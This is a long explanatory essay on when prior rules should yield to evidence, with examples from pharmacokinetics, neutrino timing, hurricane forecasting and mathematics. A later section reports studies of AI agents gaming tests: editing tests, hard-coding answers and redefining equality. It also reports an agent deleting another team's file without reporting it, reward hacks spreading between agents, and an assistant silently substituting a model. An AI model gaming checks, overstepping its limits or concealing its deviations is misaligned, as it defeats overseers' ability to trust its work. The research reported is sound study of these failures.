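The main reason not to let similar language models check one another is that they can make the same errors. Suppose a system proposes a wrong model 10% of the time. If a checker independently misses 20% of those errors, 2% of all proposals are wrong and get through. If it misses 90% of them because it learned the same error, that figure rises to 9%. A written limit based on blood flow or body size can also be wrong, but it is less likely to fail on the same cases as the language model. Developers can measure how often both fail on the same cases by running them on simulated data with known answers.

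The two approaches also work together. A language model can draft limits for hundreds of parameters, a specialist can correct them, and ordinary software can enforce them. Evans and colleagues similarly recommend that oncologists review a chatbot's prior instead of producing their own. This saves time but can anchor reviewers to the draft, as happened when companies showed doctors finished survival curves. For the few parameters that matter most, the specialist should write down a range before seeing the language model's.

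## When background knowledge should give way to evidence

In the clearance example, the best-fitting estimate was 120 L/h, and the analyst's ceiling was 90 L/h, the blood flow through the liver. The ceiling is sound, but the analyst applied it to the wrong number.

### A valid ceiling on the wrong quantity

As before, exposure is the amount of drug that reaches the bloodstream divided by clearance. After an injection into a vein, that amount is the whole dose. After a tablet it may be less, because the gut doesn't absorb all of the drug or the liver removes some on the way in. Blood samples reveal the exposure but not the fraction F that arrived, so what the software estimates is:

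dose / exposure = clearance / F

If half the dose reaches the blood, an estimate of 120 means a true clearance of 60, well below the ceiling of 90. The ceiling for the estimate should have been 90 / 0.5 = 180.

In the well-stirred model, a clearance estimate from a tablet has no upper limit. Suppose the gut absorbs all of the drug and only the liver removes it. A liver with a capacity of 900 L/h has a clearance of 82 L/h, so it removes about 91% of the drug on each pass. A swallowed drug goes through the liver before it reaches the rest of the body, so only 9.1% gets through, and the software estimates clearance as 82 / 0.091, or about 900 L/h. Under these assumptions, the estimate always equals the liver's capacity, however large that is.

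For prescribing more tablets, 120 is the right figure because it already allows for the drug that is lost. Capping it at 90 would give patients too little. For an injection, the right figure is 60.

Giving some volunteers the drug by injection would have revealed the mistake, since F is then 1. More blood samples after the tablet would only have made the estimate more precise. The informative prior has a similar problem if its mean of 50 came from injected drugs, because it then describes a different quantity from the one the software estimated.

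Before using a rule, an analyst should check which quantity it limits and under what conditions. The blood-flow ceiling also assumes that no other organ clears the drug and that the laboratory measures concentrations in whole blood, but laboratories usually measure plasma, the liquid part of blood. If the concentration in whole blood is twice that in plasma, the clearance calculated from plasma can be twice the clearance calculated from whole blood. Software can do some of this checking if each limit has a label such as "liver only, whole blood, after injection", because the program can then skip that limit when the drug is given as a tablet.

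### What it would take to overturn a rule

Rules that do apply still differ in how much evidence it should take to overturn them.

| Background knowledge | Example | What would overturn it | Suitable mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition or accounting identity | The liver can't remove more than all of the drug that reaches it | Nothing; an apparent violation means a mistake in the data or in applying the rule | Hard constraint |
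| Conservation law | An isolated system keeps its total energy | Independent experiments that still agree after a long search for errors | Hard constraint, with terms for anything that enters or leaves |
| Approximate equation | The heat equation for a metal rod | Good measurements outside the conditions it was made for | Penalty with an adjustable weight, or a learned correction |
| Empirical regularity | Blood flow through the liver is about 90 L/h | A moderate amount of good data on the relevant people | Informative prior, wide enough to cover known exceptions |
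| Expert expectation | A doctor's guess about ten-year survival | A proof, or a record of better predictions | Wide prior, or a request for a second look |
| Convention | A p-value must be below 0.01 | A practical reason to do something else | Default or tie-breaker that doesn't count as evidence |

A single rule can combine background knowledge of differing reliability. The clearance ceiling combines a definition (the liver can't remove more drug than reaches it), an empirical average (liver blood flow of 90 L/h, which varies between people and between sources) and an assumption that turned out to be false (that the estimate is a liver clearance). Only the definition should be a hard constraint. If the analyst had kept that constraint and given blood flow and bioavailability (F) their own priors, the software would have found no conflict with the estimate of 120 L/h.

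Rules can also be less certain than they look. Experts don't agree on a threshold for low blood pressure, so the exact cut-off in the AI Clinician's sepsis rules is partly a convention.

### Turning a better score into odds

Suppose a model that breaks a rule has an AIC 10 points lower than the best model that obeys it, and both have the same number of parameters. The whole difference then comes from the fit, so the data are e^(10/2) ≈ 148 times as probable under the rule-breaking model. Bayes' rule then gives:

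odds after the data = odds before the data × likelihood ratio

If the odds that the rule fails in this case were 1 to 1,000 beforehand, they are now 148 to 1,000, a probability of about 13% (148 / 1,148). The rule is probably still right, even though by a common guideline a model 10 points behind has essentially no support.

| Prior odds that the rule fails | AIC lead needed for even odds | AIC lead needed for 95% |
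|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 4.6 | 10.5 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 13.8 | 19.7 |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 27.6 | 33.5 |

These leads are not very large. Overriding a rule that somebody gives a one-in-a-million chance of failing takes only six times the lead needed to override one with a one-in-ten chance, because the likelihood ratio grows exponentially with the lead.

In practice, 13% is usually too high, because AIC uses each model's *maximized* likelihood, the likelihood at its best-fitting parameter value, even if nobody would have predicted that value. A fairer comparison averages the likelihood over the values that seemed possible beforehand. Suppose each model has one parameter, and the data determine both equally precisely. Beforehand, the rule-abiding model's parameter could have been anywhere in a range of 10 units, and the rule-breaking model's anywhere in a range of 100. Averaging then reduces the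 rule-breaking model's likelihood by ten times as much. The ratio falls from 148 to about 15, and the probability that the rule is broken falls from 13% to 1.5%. If the rule-abiding model had the wider range, that probability would rise instead, but people usually know less about what happens when a rule fails.

Searching through many rivals makes the overstatement worse. If the rule is true, the likelihood ratio for any one rival, fixed in advance, averages 1 over all the data sets that could have occurred, so it reaches 148 or more at most once in 148 times. An AI system that tries 1,000 rivals could therefore find, on average, up to about seven ratios that high by luck. The prior must also be shared among all the rivals. If the 1-to-1,000 odds are spread evenly over 1,000 ways of breaking the rule, each starts at about one in a million. If just one of them has a likelihood ratio of 148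 and the rest fit badly, the probability that the rule is broken is about 0.015%.

The likelihood may also be wrong. Suppose the software treats 20 blood readings as independent, but their errors are so correlated that they contain only as much information as 5 independent readings. The AIC lead of 10 should then be about 2.5, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 3.5.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

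Let K be the harm from keeping a broken rule, D the harm from dropping a sound one, and p the probability that the rule is broken. Dropping the rule is better when pK is greater than (1 − p)D, or:

p > D / (D + K)

If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. Suppose the rule caps clearance, so that dropping it leads to higher doses. For a chemotherapy drug, an overdose might be nine times as harmful as an underdose. The threshold is then 90%, and with prior odds of 1 to 1,000, reaching it takes an AIC lead of 18.2. For an antibiotic against a deadly infection, an underdose might be nine times as harmful as an overdose. The threshold is then 10%, so a 13% chance that the rule is broken is enough to justify the higher dose, even though the rule is probably right.

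A third option is often to run a test that settles the question. If either mistake costs 100 units and p is 13%, keeping the rule has an expected cost of 13 units, so the test is worth running if it costs less than that.

### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

In September 2011, the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos, particles that have very little mass and pass easily through rock, had travelled faster than light from the CERN laboratory near Geneva to a detector at Gran Sasso in Italy. Silicon Republic gives the excess speed as 20 parts per million. Light takes 2.4 milliseconds to travel the 730 km, so the neutrinos seemed to arrive 50 or 60 nanoseconds early.

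The beam came in pulses of 10.5 microseconds, far too long to time a single neutrino. The corrected version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) describes how the team instead recorded the shape of each pulse and the arrival times of 15,223 neutrinos. They then found the time shift that made the arrivals most probable given the pulses. The reported speed was a maximum-likelihood estimate, like the clearance of 120.

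The statistical error in the corrected analysis is 7.4 nanoseconds. Even a 50-nanosecond lead would be 6.8 times that error, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 8 billion. On the simple odds calculation, this would overturn a rule with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing.

But that calculation leaves out faulty equipment. Suppose that before the experiment, the chance that neutrinos could travel this fast was one in a million, and the chance of an undetected timing error of this size was one in a hundred. Both explanations predict early arrivals, so the error stays 10,000 times as probable as the fast neutrinos however many neutrinos the team records, and the team needs a different kind of evidence to tell the two apart.

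In 1987, detectors had already picked up neutrinos from an exploding star, and their arrival time showed that their speed was within two parts per billion of the speed of light. If they had traveled 20 parts per million faster than light, they would have arrived more than three years before it. This didn't quite settle the matter, because OPERA's neutrinos had over a thousand times as much energy, and speed might have depended on energy. It was therefore unclear whether the earlier measurement applied to OPERA's neutrinos, and the scope of the liver ceiling should have been questioned in the same way.

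The team then checked its clocks. An optical cable was not properly connected, which delayed a timing signal by 73 nanoseconds and made the neutrinos look early. An oscillator was also running slightly fast, which made them look late. Physics Today's *CERN issues statement about OPERA neutrino result* (2012) shows that the team disclosed both suspected faults, including the one whose correction would have made the neutrinos look even faster. Disclosing both matters because people who expect a rule to hold may stop looking once they find an error that explains the apparent violation.

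The team also confirmed the cable fault without assuming anything about the speed of neutrinos. Muons, particles produced by cosmic rays, sometimes crossed OPERA and then another detector 160 metres away. The measured time between the two jumped by about 73 nanoseconds in August 2008 and returned to normal in December 2011, when the cable was reconnected. After corrections, the neutrinos were 6.5 nanoseconds early, with statistical and systematic errors of 7 to 8 nanoseconds each. CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* adds that four experiments at Gran Sasso, including OPERA, measured neutrino speeds consistent with the speed of light.

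The rule was right, but imposing it as a hard constraint would have been a bad way to analyse these data. It was better to report the anomaly and keep believing the rule, because software that allowed no speed above that of light would have returned exactly that speed, and the loose cable might have gone unnoticed.

### Forecasting hurricanes without the equations

Traditional hurricane models solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. Google DeepMind's model instead learns patterns from past weather. The forecaster James Franklin, quoted by Michigan Public (2025), says such models look for relationships "in very subtle ways that a person could not extract on their own".

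Models based on physical equations haven't produced the best storm track forecasts, though many meteorologists would once have expected them to. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports Franklin's comparison for the season up to September 6. DeepMind's model predicted tracks better than every other publicly available model in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. It also beat the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days, and had beaten them at most lead times in 2025. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its three-day cyclone forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

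This is much stronger evidence than a good fit. The model made its forecasts before the storms arrived, so nobody could have adjusted it to match them, and a former branch chief of the hurricane center scored it against competing forecasts. The result also held over two seasons.

It still applies only to what Franklin measured. On storm strength, DeepMind's model only matched the official forecast, and a method that blends several models and corrects their biases did better than either. The difference between track and strength was starker for a learned model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that it beat the Centre's physics-based model on tracks in 2025 but had practically no skill at predicting strength. The Centre has since introduced a correction that cut the error in strength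 to a third of its previous size when tested on the 2025 storms. A forecaster who had concluded from the tracks that learned models are better would have badly underestimated some storms.

Average accuracy also doesn't cover everything users need. In September 2026, DeepMind's model had the lowest track error for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii, but its early forecasts jumped around. The official forecast, which Franklin thought had settled on the right track sooner, moved steadily east. Steadiness matters to officials deciding whether to evacuate an island.

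Here, a record of better predictions overturned the expectation that explicitly solving approximate equations would give the best forecasts, and it is the right kind of evidence for doing so. It did not overturn any physical law, and the atmosphere still conserves energy.

### A proof that contradicted the experts

Multiplying two n × n matrices (square tables of numbers) the usual way takes about n³ multiplications. Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that n^2.81 operations are enough. The smallest achievable power is called the *exponent of matrix multiplication*. It can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries.

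By 2024, researchers had lowered the best known exponent for matrix multiplication to about 2.371, and many expected it to fall to 2 eventually (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof that 9/4 is achievable. Pass (2026) then proved this independently with an explicit construction in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, and Shpilka (2026) also gave an explicit algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. On November 24, OpenAI proved that no method can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. For 10,000 × 10,000 matrices, this means ten times as many operations as an exponent of 2, ignoring constants.

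The case for 2 rested on expert expectation and was fairly weak. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident of it, although there was no strong argument for it. The long decline from 3 probably made 2 look like the natural end point.

The proof would have justified overriding even a strong background belief. Suppose somebody was 99% sure that the exponent is 2. An AIC lead of 10 would raise the probability of a higher exponent from 1% to 60%. If the evidence were instead a proof checked by Lean, a program that verifies every logical step, and the chance of a false claim passing that check were one in 100,000, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the exponent is higher. A proof that no method can beat 9/4 also covers methods nobody has thought of, while a fit score such as AIC leaves open whether some untried model would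 do better.

An unchecked proof deserves less weight. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in October after a sign error, and none had been checked in Lean. Once a proof has been checked, the main remaining question is whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Here the statement is short. It is about how the number of additions, subtractions and multiplications grows with n, so it is little help in predicting how fast a real computer will multiply ordinary matrices.

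Scope matters even more when a theorem concerns a physical equation. In September 2026, as Scientific American reported, OpenAI's AI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard description of fluid flow, can on rare occasions predict infinite speeds. The theorem is certain, but no real fluid will reach infinite speed, so the equations must stop describing the fluid at some point before that. A recommendation that relied on such a solution would be physically impossible even though its mathematics was correct.

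### The bitter lesson and the replies to it

The success of learned hurricane models fits an older argument by Sutton (2019). In *The Bitter Lesson*, he argues that AI researchers keep building human knowledge into their systems, which helps in the short run but later holds back progress. Computing power keeps getting cheaper, so general methods that can use more of it, mainly search and learning, eventually outperform systems built on human knowledge. The chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search rather than human understanding of the game. Go programs later improved by playing against themselves, and speech researchers abandoned hand-written knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

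If Sutton is right, many hand-written constraints and priors are stopgaps. Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that researchers had only moved the human knowledge into the design of the networks and the labelling of the training data. His main example was the convolutional network, which people designed to recognize an object wherever it appears in an image. He also argued that a fair comparison should count everything each approach uses, including data, electricity and human effort.

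That example is weaker now because vision transformers, which have much less of this structure built in, have overtaken convolutional networks, as Nottingham points out in *the bitter lesson six years on*. But they needed more than 300 million training images, which tends to support Brooks's point about cost. A hospital with 28 glioblastoma patients can't replace a prior with more computing power, because that wouldn't give it more patients to learn from.

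Doumèche's threshold quantifies part of this disagreement by showing roughly how many observations it takes before a slightly wrong equation stops speeding up learning. Sutton describes what happens as data and computing grow, but many clinical recommendations have to be made long before that growth happens.

*The Immortal Science of ML* (Andrews, 2025) argues that machine learning can't infer anything without some conceptual or theoretical assumptions, so the choice is which assumptions to make. Those that enter through training data can be harder to notice than a written rule. For example, *Position* (2024) warns that models trained to imitate physical simulations amplify confirmation bias. A scientist who then treats the model's agreement with the simulation as independent support is counting the same assumption twice.

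The programs in Sutton's own examples also discarded only some human knowledge. The Go programs dropped human advice about good moves, which is expert expectation, but kept the rules of the game, which are definitions and were needed to determine the winner.

Simulations of atoms show why the grade of a rule matters. A network can predict the energy of a group of atoms and calculate the forces from how that energy changes as the atoms move, which guarantees that the forces conserve energy. It can also predict the forces directly, which is two to three times faster. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) notes that direct prediction sometimes gives lower errors on benchmarks, so a user who chose by score alone might lose the guarantee that energy is conserved.

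Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, simulated liquid water that should have stayed near 300 kelvin (27°C). With directly predicted forces, the water heated up by about 7 degrees per trillionth of a second, and with a widely used general-purpose model it heated up ten times as fast. Each force was only slightly wrong, but the errors kept adding energy. Artificially holding the average temperature steady hid the problem without solving it. With the general-purpose model, the hydrogen atoms were then 36 degrees too hot and the oxygen atoms 70 degrees too cold.

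Another physical rule, that rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy, was much easier for networks to learn. Researchers can train a network on rotated copies of its training examples, and any remaining error is easy to measure and correct. Energy conservation has no such shortcut, because it constrains how the forces at different positions relate to one another.

Bigi and colleagues expect larger data sets and better networks to reduce the heating. For now, they recommend using the fast forces for most steps and the energy-conserving ones every eighth step. In their tests, this was about 20% slower than using the fast forces alone and gave almost the same results as a simulation that conserved energy throughout.

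## What an AI assistant should do when the user's criterion picks an implausible answer

An assistant that notices a conflict between the score and background knowledge has to decide what to tell a user who may have asked only for the best score. Suppose a drug modeller uploads blood-sample data from volunteers and writes, "Fit these models and recommend the one with the lowest AIC." The volunteers had a 50 mg injection on one day and a 200 mg tablet on another, so the software can estimate F, the fraction of the tablet's drug that reaches the bloodstream.

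| Model | Parameters | −2 log-likelihood | AIC | F | Tablet dose to replace a 60 mg injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant clearance, F fixed | 6 | 392 | 404 | 100% | 60 mg |
| Constant clearance, F estimated | 7 | 388 | 402 | 120% | 50 mg |
| Saturable elimination, F estimated | 8 | 387 | 403 | 80% | 75 mg |

(The last column is 60 mg divided by F, which assumes that doses this small don't saturate elimination.)

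The model with the lowest AIC estimates F, the fraction of a tablet's drug that reaches the bloodstream, at 120%. Unlike the clearance ceiling, the 100% limit on F follows from its definition, so this estimate can't be right. The error could have several causes. The estimate has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so if F is really 100%, noise would push the estimate to 120% or higher about 2% of the time. Some of the injected drug may have stayed in the syringe. If only 40 of the 50 mg reached the volunteers, correcting the records would lower the estimate to 96%. Or the body may clear the drug more slowly at the tablet's higher concentrations, in which case a model with constant clearance would overestimate how much drug the tablet delivered.

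### Five possible responses

| Response | What the assistant recommends | Does the user learn of the problem? | Who chooses the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply silently | The 120% model | Only by reading the parameter estimates | The user, without a relevant fact |
| Substitute silently | The 80% model | No | The assistant |
| Comply and flag | The 120% model, with a warning | Yes | The user |
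| Present both | Neither, until the user chooses | Yes, along with what each model implies | The user |
| Ask | Nothing, until the user replies | Yes, if the question explains the reason | The user |

An assistant that reports the AIC winner without comment follows the instruction exactly, but a user who reads only the recommendation will replace a 60 mg injection with a 50 mg tablet. If F is really 80%, patients will absorb 40 mg, two-thirds of what they need. Some users want the AIC winner even when it is absurd. Huang and colleagues, for example, needed it to measure how often AIC picks the wrong drug model. But a one-sentence warning would hardly inconvenience even those users.

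If the assistant silently substitutes another model, the dose may be better, but the user will then falsely report that the 80% model had the lowest AIC. The assistant may also be wrong about what is plausible. In the clearance example, quietly capping the estimate at 90 L/h would have led to patients getting too little drug and hidden the only clue. The user may also have a good reason for using AIC, such as a study plan that fixed the criterion before anyone saw the data.

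The choice of criterion therefore belongs to the user. That choice doesn't make 120% possible, though, so the assistant should still report the problem.

A short warning is enough if the user only needs a ranking for an appendix. If the models lead to different decisions, as they do here, the assistant should present both.

The assistant should ask first when a wrong guess would do more harm than the delay. Suppose one user in five would prefer a different model, and switching takes 10 minutes. Guessing then wastes 2 minutes on average, so it isn't worth holding up the work for an hour to ask. The assistant can fit the models and include the question with the results. But if its next step is to load the selected model into a hospital's dosing software overnight, it should stop and ask.

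### What a good answer would say

For this request, a good reply might read:

> The constant-clearance model with F estimated has the lowest AIC (402), but I wouldn't use it for dosing yet because it puts F at 120%, and a tablet can't deliver more drug than it contains. The saturable model puts F at 80%, and its AIC is only 1 point higher, which is too small a difference to choose between them. To replace a 60 mg injection, the constant-clearance model implies a 50 mg tablet and the saturable model implies 75 mg. The 120% could come from noise, an error in the recorded injection doses, or slower elimination at the tablet's higher concentrations. I haven't seen the original dose records, so I suggest checking those first. If they are correct, a second injection at a higher dose would show whether elimination slows down. If you only need the AIC ranking, I can write it up as it stands.

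The reply first gives the answer the user asked for, so a reader who wants only that can stop there. It states the disagreement in milligrams, which a doctor can judge more easily than AIC points, and names a check that could settle it.

The assistant should word its objection less strongly when the background knowledge behind it is less certain. If a user estimates a drug's clearance at 120 L/h from tablet data, the assistant should say that the figure is above typical liver blood flow, but that this limit may not apply to tablets. Calling the estimate impossible could lead the user to reject a correct result.

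### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Claude should read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally and consider the goals and unstated standards behind them. It should share relevant information by default. If a course of action looks mistaken, Claude should say so but respect the user's decision. It shouldn't do something other than what the user requested without permission, or deliver a weaker result while pretending otherwise.

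OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The Spec sets up a *chain of command*, in which OpenAI's rules outrank the instructions of developers who build on its models, and those outrank the user's. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists the defaults in the first version, which included asking clarifying questions when necessary and being helpful without overstepping. When OpenAI announced a later version, it stressed that users should make their own decisions and can override most of the guidelines.

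The 2025 versions of the Spec say a model should consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. If the instruction may conflict with the user's broader goals, the model should point this out briefly and then respect the user's choice. It should also weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the disruption of interrupting the user.

Applying these general principles to the drug models takes some inference. Silent substitution conflicts with them most clearly, because the assistant does something the user didn't request and hides it. Silent compliance is harder to defend than it looks, since an impossible F is obviously relevant to somebody choosing a model. Flagging the problem and presenting both models fit the principles well. So does the user's right to knowingly choose the implausible model, at least when the result is a table in a paper. If the result is a patient's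 dose, the assistant has more reason to object, because somebody other than the user bears the risk.

### Models that pass the test and miss the point

Publishing a principle doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested what coding agents do when a formal check contradicts its evident purpose. It used programming tasks with a written specification and automatic tests, but changed the tests so that no correct program could pass. In one kind of task, a single expected answer was wrong, as if a test required 2 + 2 to equal 5. In the other, two tests required different answers for the same input.

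Under the main instructions, the agents were to follow the specification, and to stop and explain if the tests were flawed. A program could pass the tests only by violating the specification, so Zhong and colleagues counted every pass as cheating. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote programs that recognized a particular test and returned the answer it required, or that redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded.

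On tasks from real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one expected answer was wrong and 54% of the time when the tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong expected answer, it cheated only 2.9% of the time. The rates also depended heavily on what the agents could do and what the instructions said.

| Change, for tasks with contradictory tests | GPT-5's cheating rate before | After |
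|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, short problems | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions, software projects | 66% | 54% |
| Option to flag the task for a human, software projects | 54% | 9% |

The instructions already told the agents to stop, but adding an option to flag a task still lowered the rate for OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%. It had much less effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The option let an agent end the task by reporting the problem, whereas an agent without it that failed the tests got feedback and had to keep submitting. A developer who wants an assistant to report implausible winners should therefore give it a way to do so, because an assistant can't follow the user's criterion and also flag the result if the software accepts only the name of a model.

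These rates don't show how often an assistant would recommend the 120% model without a warning. The agents had explicit instructions to put the specification first, whereas the drug modeller asked for the lowest AIC. Recommending the 120% model would follow the modeller's request, and the assistant's mistake would be leaving out the warning.

The models in that study are also more than a year old. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often newer agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in a shared store of files. One agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing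 a report. This freed the space, but in a way that nobody who asked for it would have wanted.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom is too large to be chance, but small differences mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself. Because the tasks differ from those in *ImpossibleBench*, the fall from GPT-5's 54% to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% doesn't measure progress.

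Even good models may behave worse in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected.

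If several agents search for drug models and share a log, they may copy a rejected model even if it has a label such as "rejected, F above 100%". Keeping such models out of the shared log and showing them to the user separately is probably safer.

### Showing the trade-off instead of one winner

AIC selects the 120% model partly because its penalty is 2 points per parameter. Estimating F improves the fit by 4 points, and adding saturable elimination improves it by 1 more. If the penalty were above 4 points, the model with F fixed at 100% would score best. The 120% model scores best when the penalty is between 1 and 4, and the 80% model when it is below 1. With 55 or more observations, BIC's penalty exceeds 4 points, so BIC would select the 100% model. The user may not realize that the recommended dose depends on this penalty.

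*Multi-objective search* does not require choosing w in advance. One model *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The search returns the *Pareto front*, the set of models that no other model dominates. All three drug models are on the front for fit and number of parameters, because each extra parameter improves the fit. The model with the lowest AIC is always on this front (barring exact ties), since any model that dominated it would have a lower AIC.

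Li, Sale and colleagues added this method to pyDarwin, a program that searches for drug models (*Multi-objective optimization in population pharmacokinetic model selection and optimization*, 2026). Their algorithm starts with random models, then combines and alters the better ones over 30 generations. It favours models that few others dominate and keeps them spread out along the front, so that the user doesn't get 20 near-copies.

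They tested it on data for a cancer drug and three antipsychotics, and compared it with a search that used a single score. That score penalized models 10 points for each parameter and 100 for each failed technical check. The model with the best score appeared on the front for three of the four drugs. For the fourth, that model may have been missing because neither search tries every model, or because the single score also included the technical checks.

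For the cancer drug, the models on the front had between 5 and 23 parameters. Li and colleagues examined four of them, with 5, 9, 11 and 16 parameters. The four models' estimates of clearance ranged only from 8.4 to 9.7 L/h, but the simplest model badly misjudged how much concentrations vary between patients. A user who needs a typical patient's average exposure could therefore pick almost any of the four, but a user worried about unusually high concentrations would need to choose more carefully. Reporting only one model would have hidden this difference. Every model on the front for clozapine, an antipsychotic, included a difference in clearance between men and women, so that finding depends less on the choice of model.

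The front can still contain bad models. In the conference abstract *Multi-objective Optimization for Population Pharmacokinetic Model Selection in pyDarwin*, eight of the nine models with more than 17 parameters failed to converge, meaning the software never reached stable estimates.

Biological plausibility wasn't one of the search's objectives. Li and colleagues leave it to the modeller, who should exclude implausible options before the search and review the short list afterward. For example, changing a tablet's formulation shouldn't change how fast the body clears the drug from the blood, so the search shouldn't consider that effect.

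An assistant that reviews only the short list can miss a plausible model that has already been eliminated. Suppose the 80% model had a −2 log-likelihood of 389 instead of 387. The 120% model would then have both fewer parameters and a better fit, so it would dominate the 80% model, and the user would never see the plausible alternative. Counting broken physiological limits as a third objective would keep the 80% model on the front. The assistant could then show the user the best-fitting model that breaks no limits next to the best-fitting model overall.

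### Leaving the doctor to catch the mistake

One argument for silent compliance is that an expert user will notice anything absurd. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran et al., 2025) tested this in a mock hospital ward with a mannequin, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. Thirty-eight intensive care doctors each prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for six patients with sepsis, saw an AI recommendation for each patient, and could then change their doses. They also said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

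The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves. Four of each doctor's six were safe and two were unsafe, with extreme doses of one or both treatments. The unsafe ones came with no warning and were presented as confidently as the rest.

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations. The figure rises to 92% if you include doctors who asked for a senior opinion, which would probably have caught the problem. They also stopped 29% of the safe ones. Stopping those wasn't necessarily a mistake, because nobody knows the best doses for sepsis and the doctors' own prescriptions varied widely.

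A third of the recommendations in this study were unsafe. If a real system gave unsafe recommendations 1% of the time and doctors reacted the same way, they would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe recommendations in every 1,000. They would also stop about 287 of the 990 safe ones, so 97% of the recommendations they stopped would be safe. The doctors would prevent most of the harm but lose much of the system's benefit.

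Doctors on real wards may catch fewer errors. Those in the study had no time pressure, knew that nobody had tested the system on live patients, and faced extreme doses. A dose that is wrong by a third would be much harder to spot. After seeing unsafe advice, the doctors looked longer at the AI's screen but spent no longer on its explanations, and they didn't go back to the patient's chart or monitor any more than after safe advice. In two of 38 attempts, the nurse persuaded a junior doctor to allow an unsafe recommendation.

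Other experts have done far worse. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. In the paper's own experiment, 86 intensive care doctors prescribed for patients described on a screen. Seeing an AI suggestion shifted the fluid dose they prescribed by an average of 90 mL per hour, and a suggestion with an explanation shifted it by about as much (85 mL per hour).

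Those explanations listed the factors that had most influenced the AI, but a doctor can't tell from such a list whether the dose is wrong. A warning such as "in this model, a tablet delivers 120% of its contents" is easier to act on. Neither experiment tested warnings of that kind, so how much they would help is unknown.

### Warnings that people stop reading

The main objection to flagging is that people ignore warnings they see all the time. Hospital staff call this *alert fatigue*. Prescribing software can produce so many alerts that doctors dismiss them without reading them, including the rare one that matters.

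An assistant could easily cause the same problem. Suppose it checks 20 parameters in each analysis and warns the user whenever one falls outside the range that contains 95% of earlier estimates. If the parameters are independent, 64% of analyses will trigger at least one warning even when nothing is wrong (1 − 0.95²⁰). With a 99.9% range, only 2% will, but the assistant will also miss more real mistakes.

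The assistant should rank problems by their effect on the decision as well as by how surprising they are. An F of 120% belongs at the top of the reply because it is impossible and changes the tablet dose. A slightly unusual absorption rate that changes nothing can go in a table at the end. Once the user has replied that the injection records are wrong and a correction is coming, the assistant shouldn't repeat the warning each time it refits the models.

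For the few mistakes that could seriously hurt somebody, the assistant can require an answer before it continues. This works only if it happens rarely and somebody is there to reply. If the models run overnight, the assistant should save the results, leave the dosing software unchanged, and put the question at the top of the morning's report.

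## Testing for both kinds of mistake

Suppose a tester collects 100 cases where the best-fitting answer breaks a true rule and 100 where the rule is false. The tester then counts how often each system keeps the rule.

| System | Keeps the rule when it is true | Keeps the rule when it is false | Correct decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 110 |
| B | 85 | 20 | 165 |
| Never drops a rule | 100 | 100 | 100 |

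A barely responds to evidence, since it keeps the rule almost as often when the rule is false as when it is true. It scores slightly better than B on the first set, but a gap of five cases could easily be chance, and a system that ignores the data and always keeps the rule would get a perfect score on that set.

B's decisions are also more informative. When B drops a rule, the odds that the rule is false rise by a factor of 80 / 15 = 5.3, compared with a factor of only 2 when A drops one.

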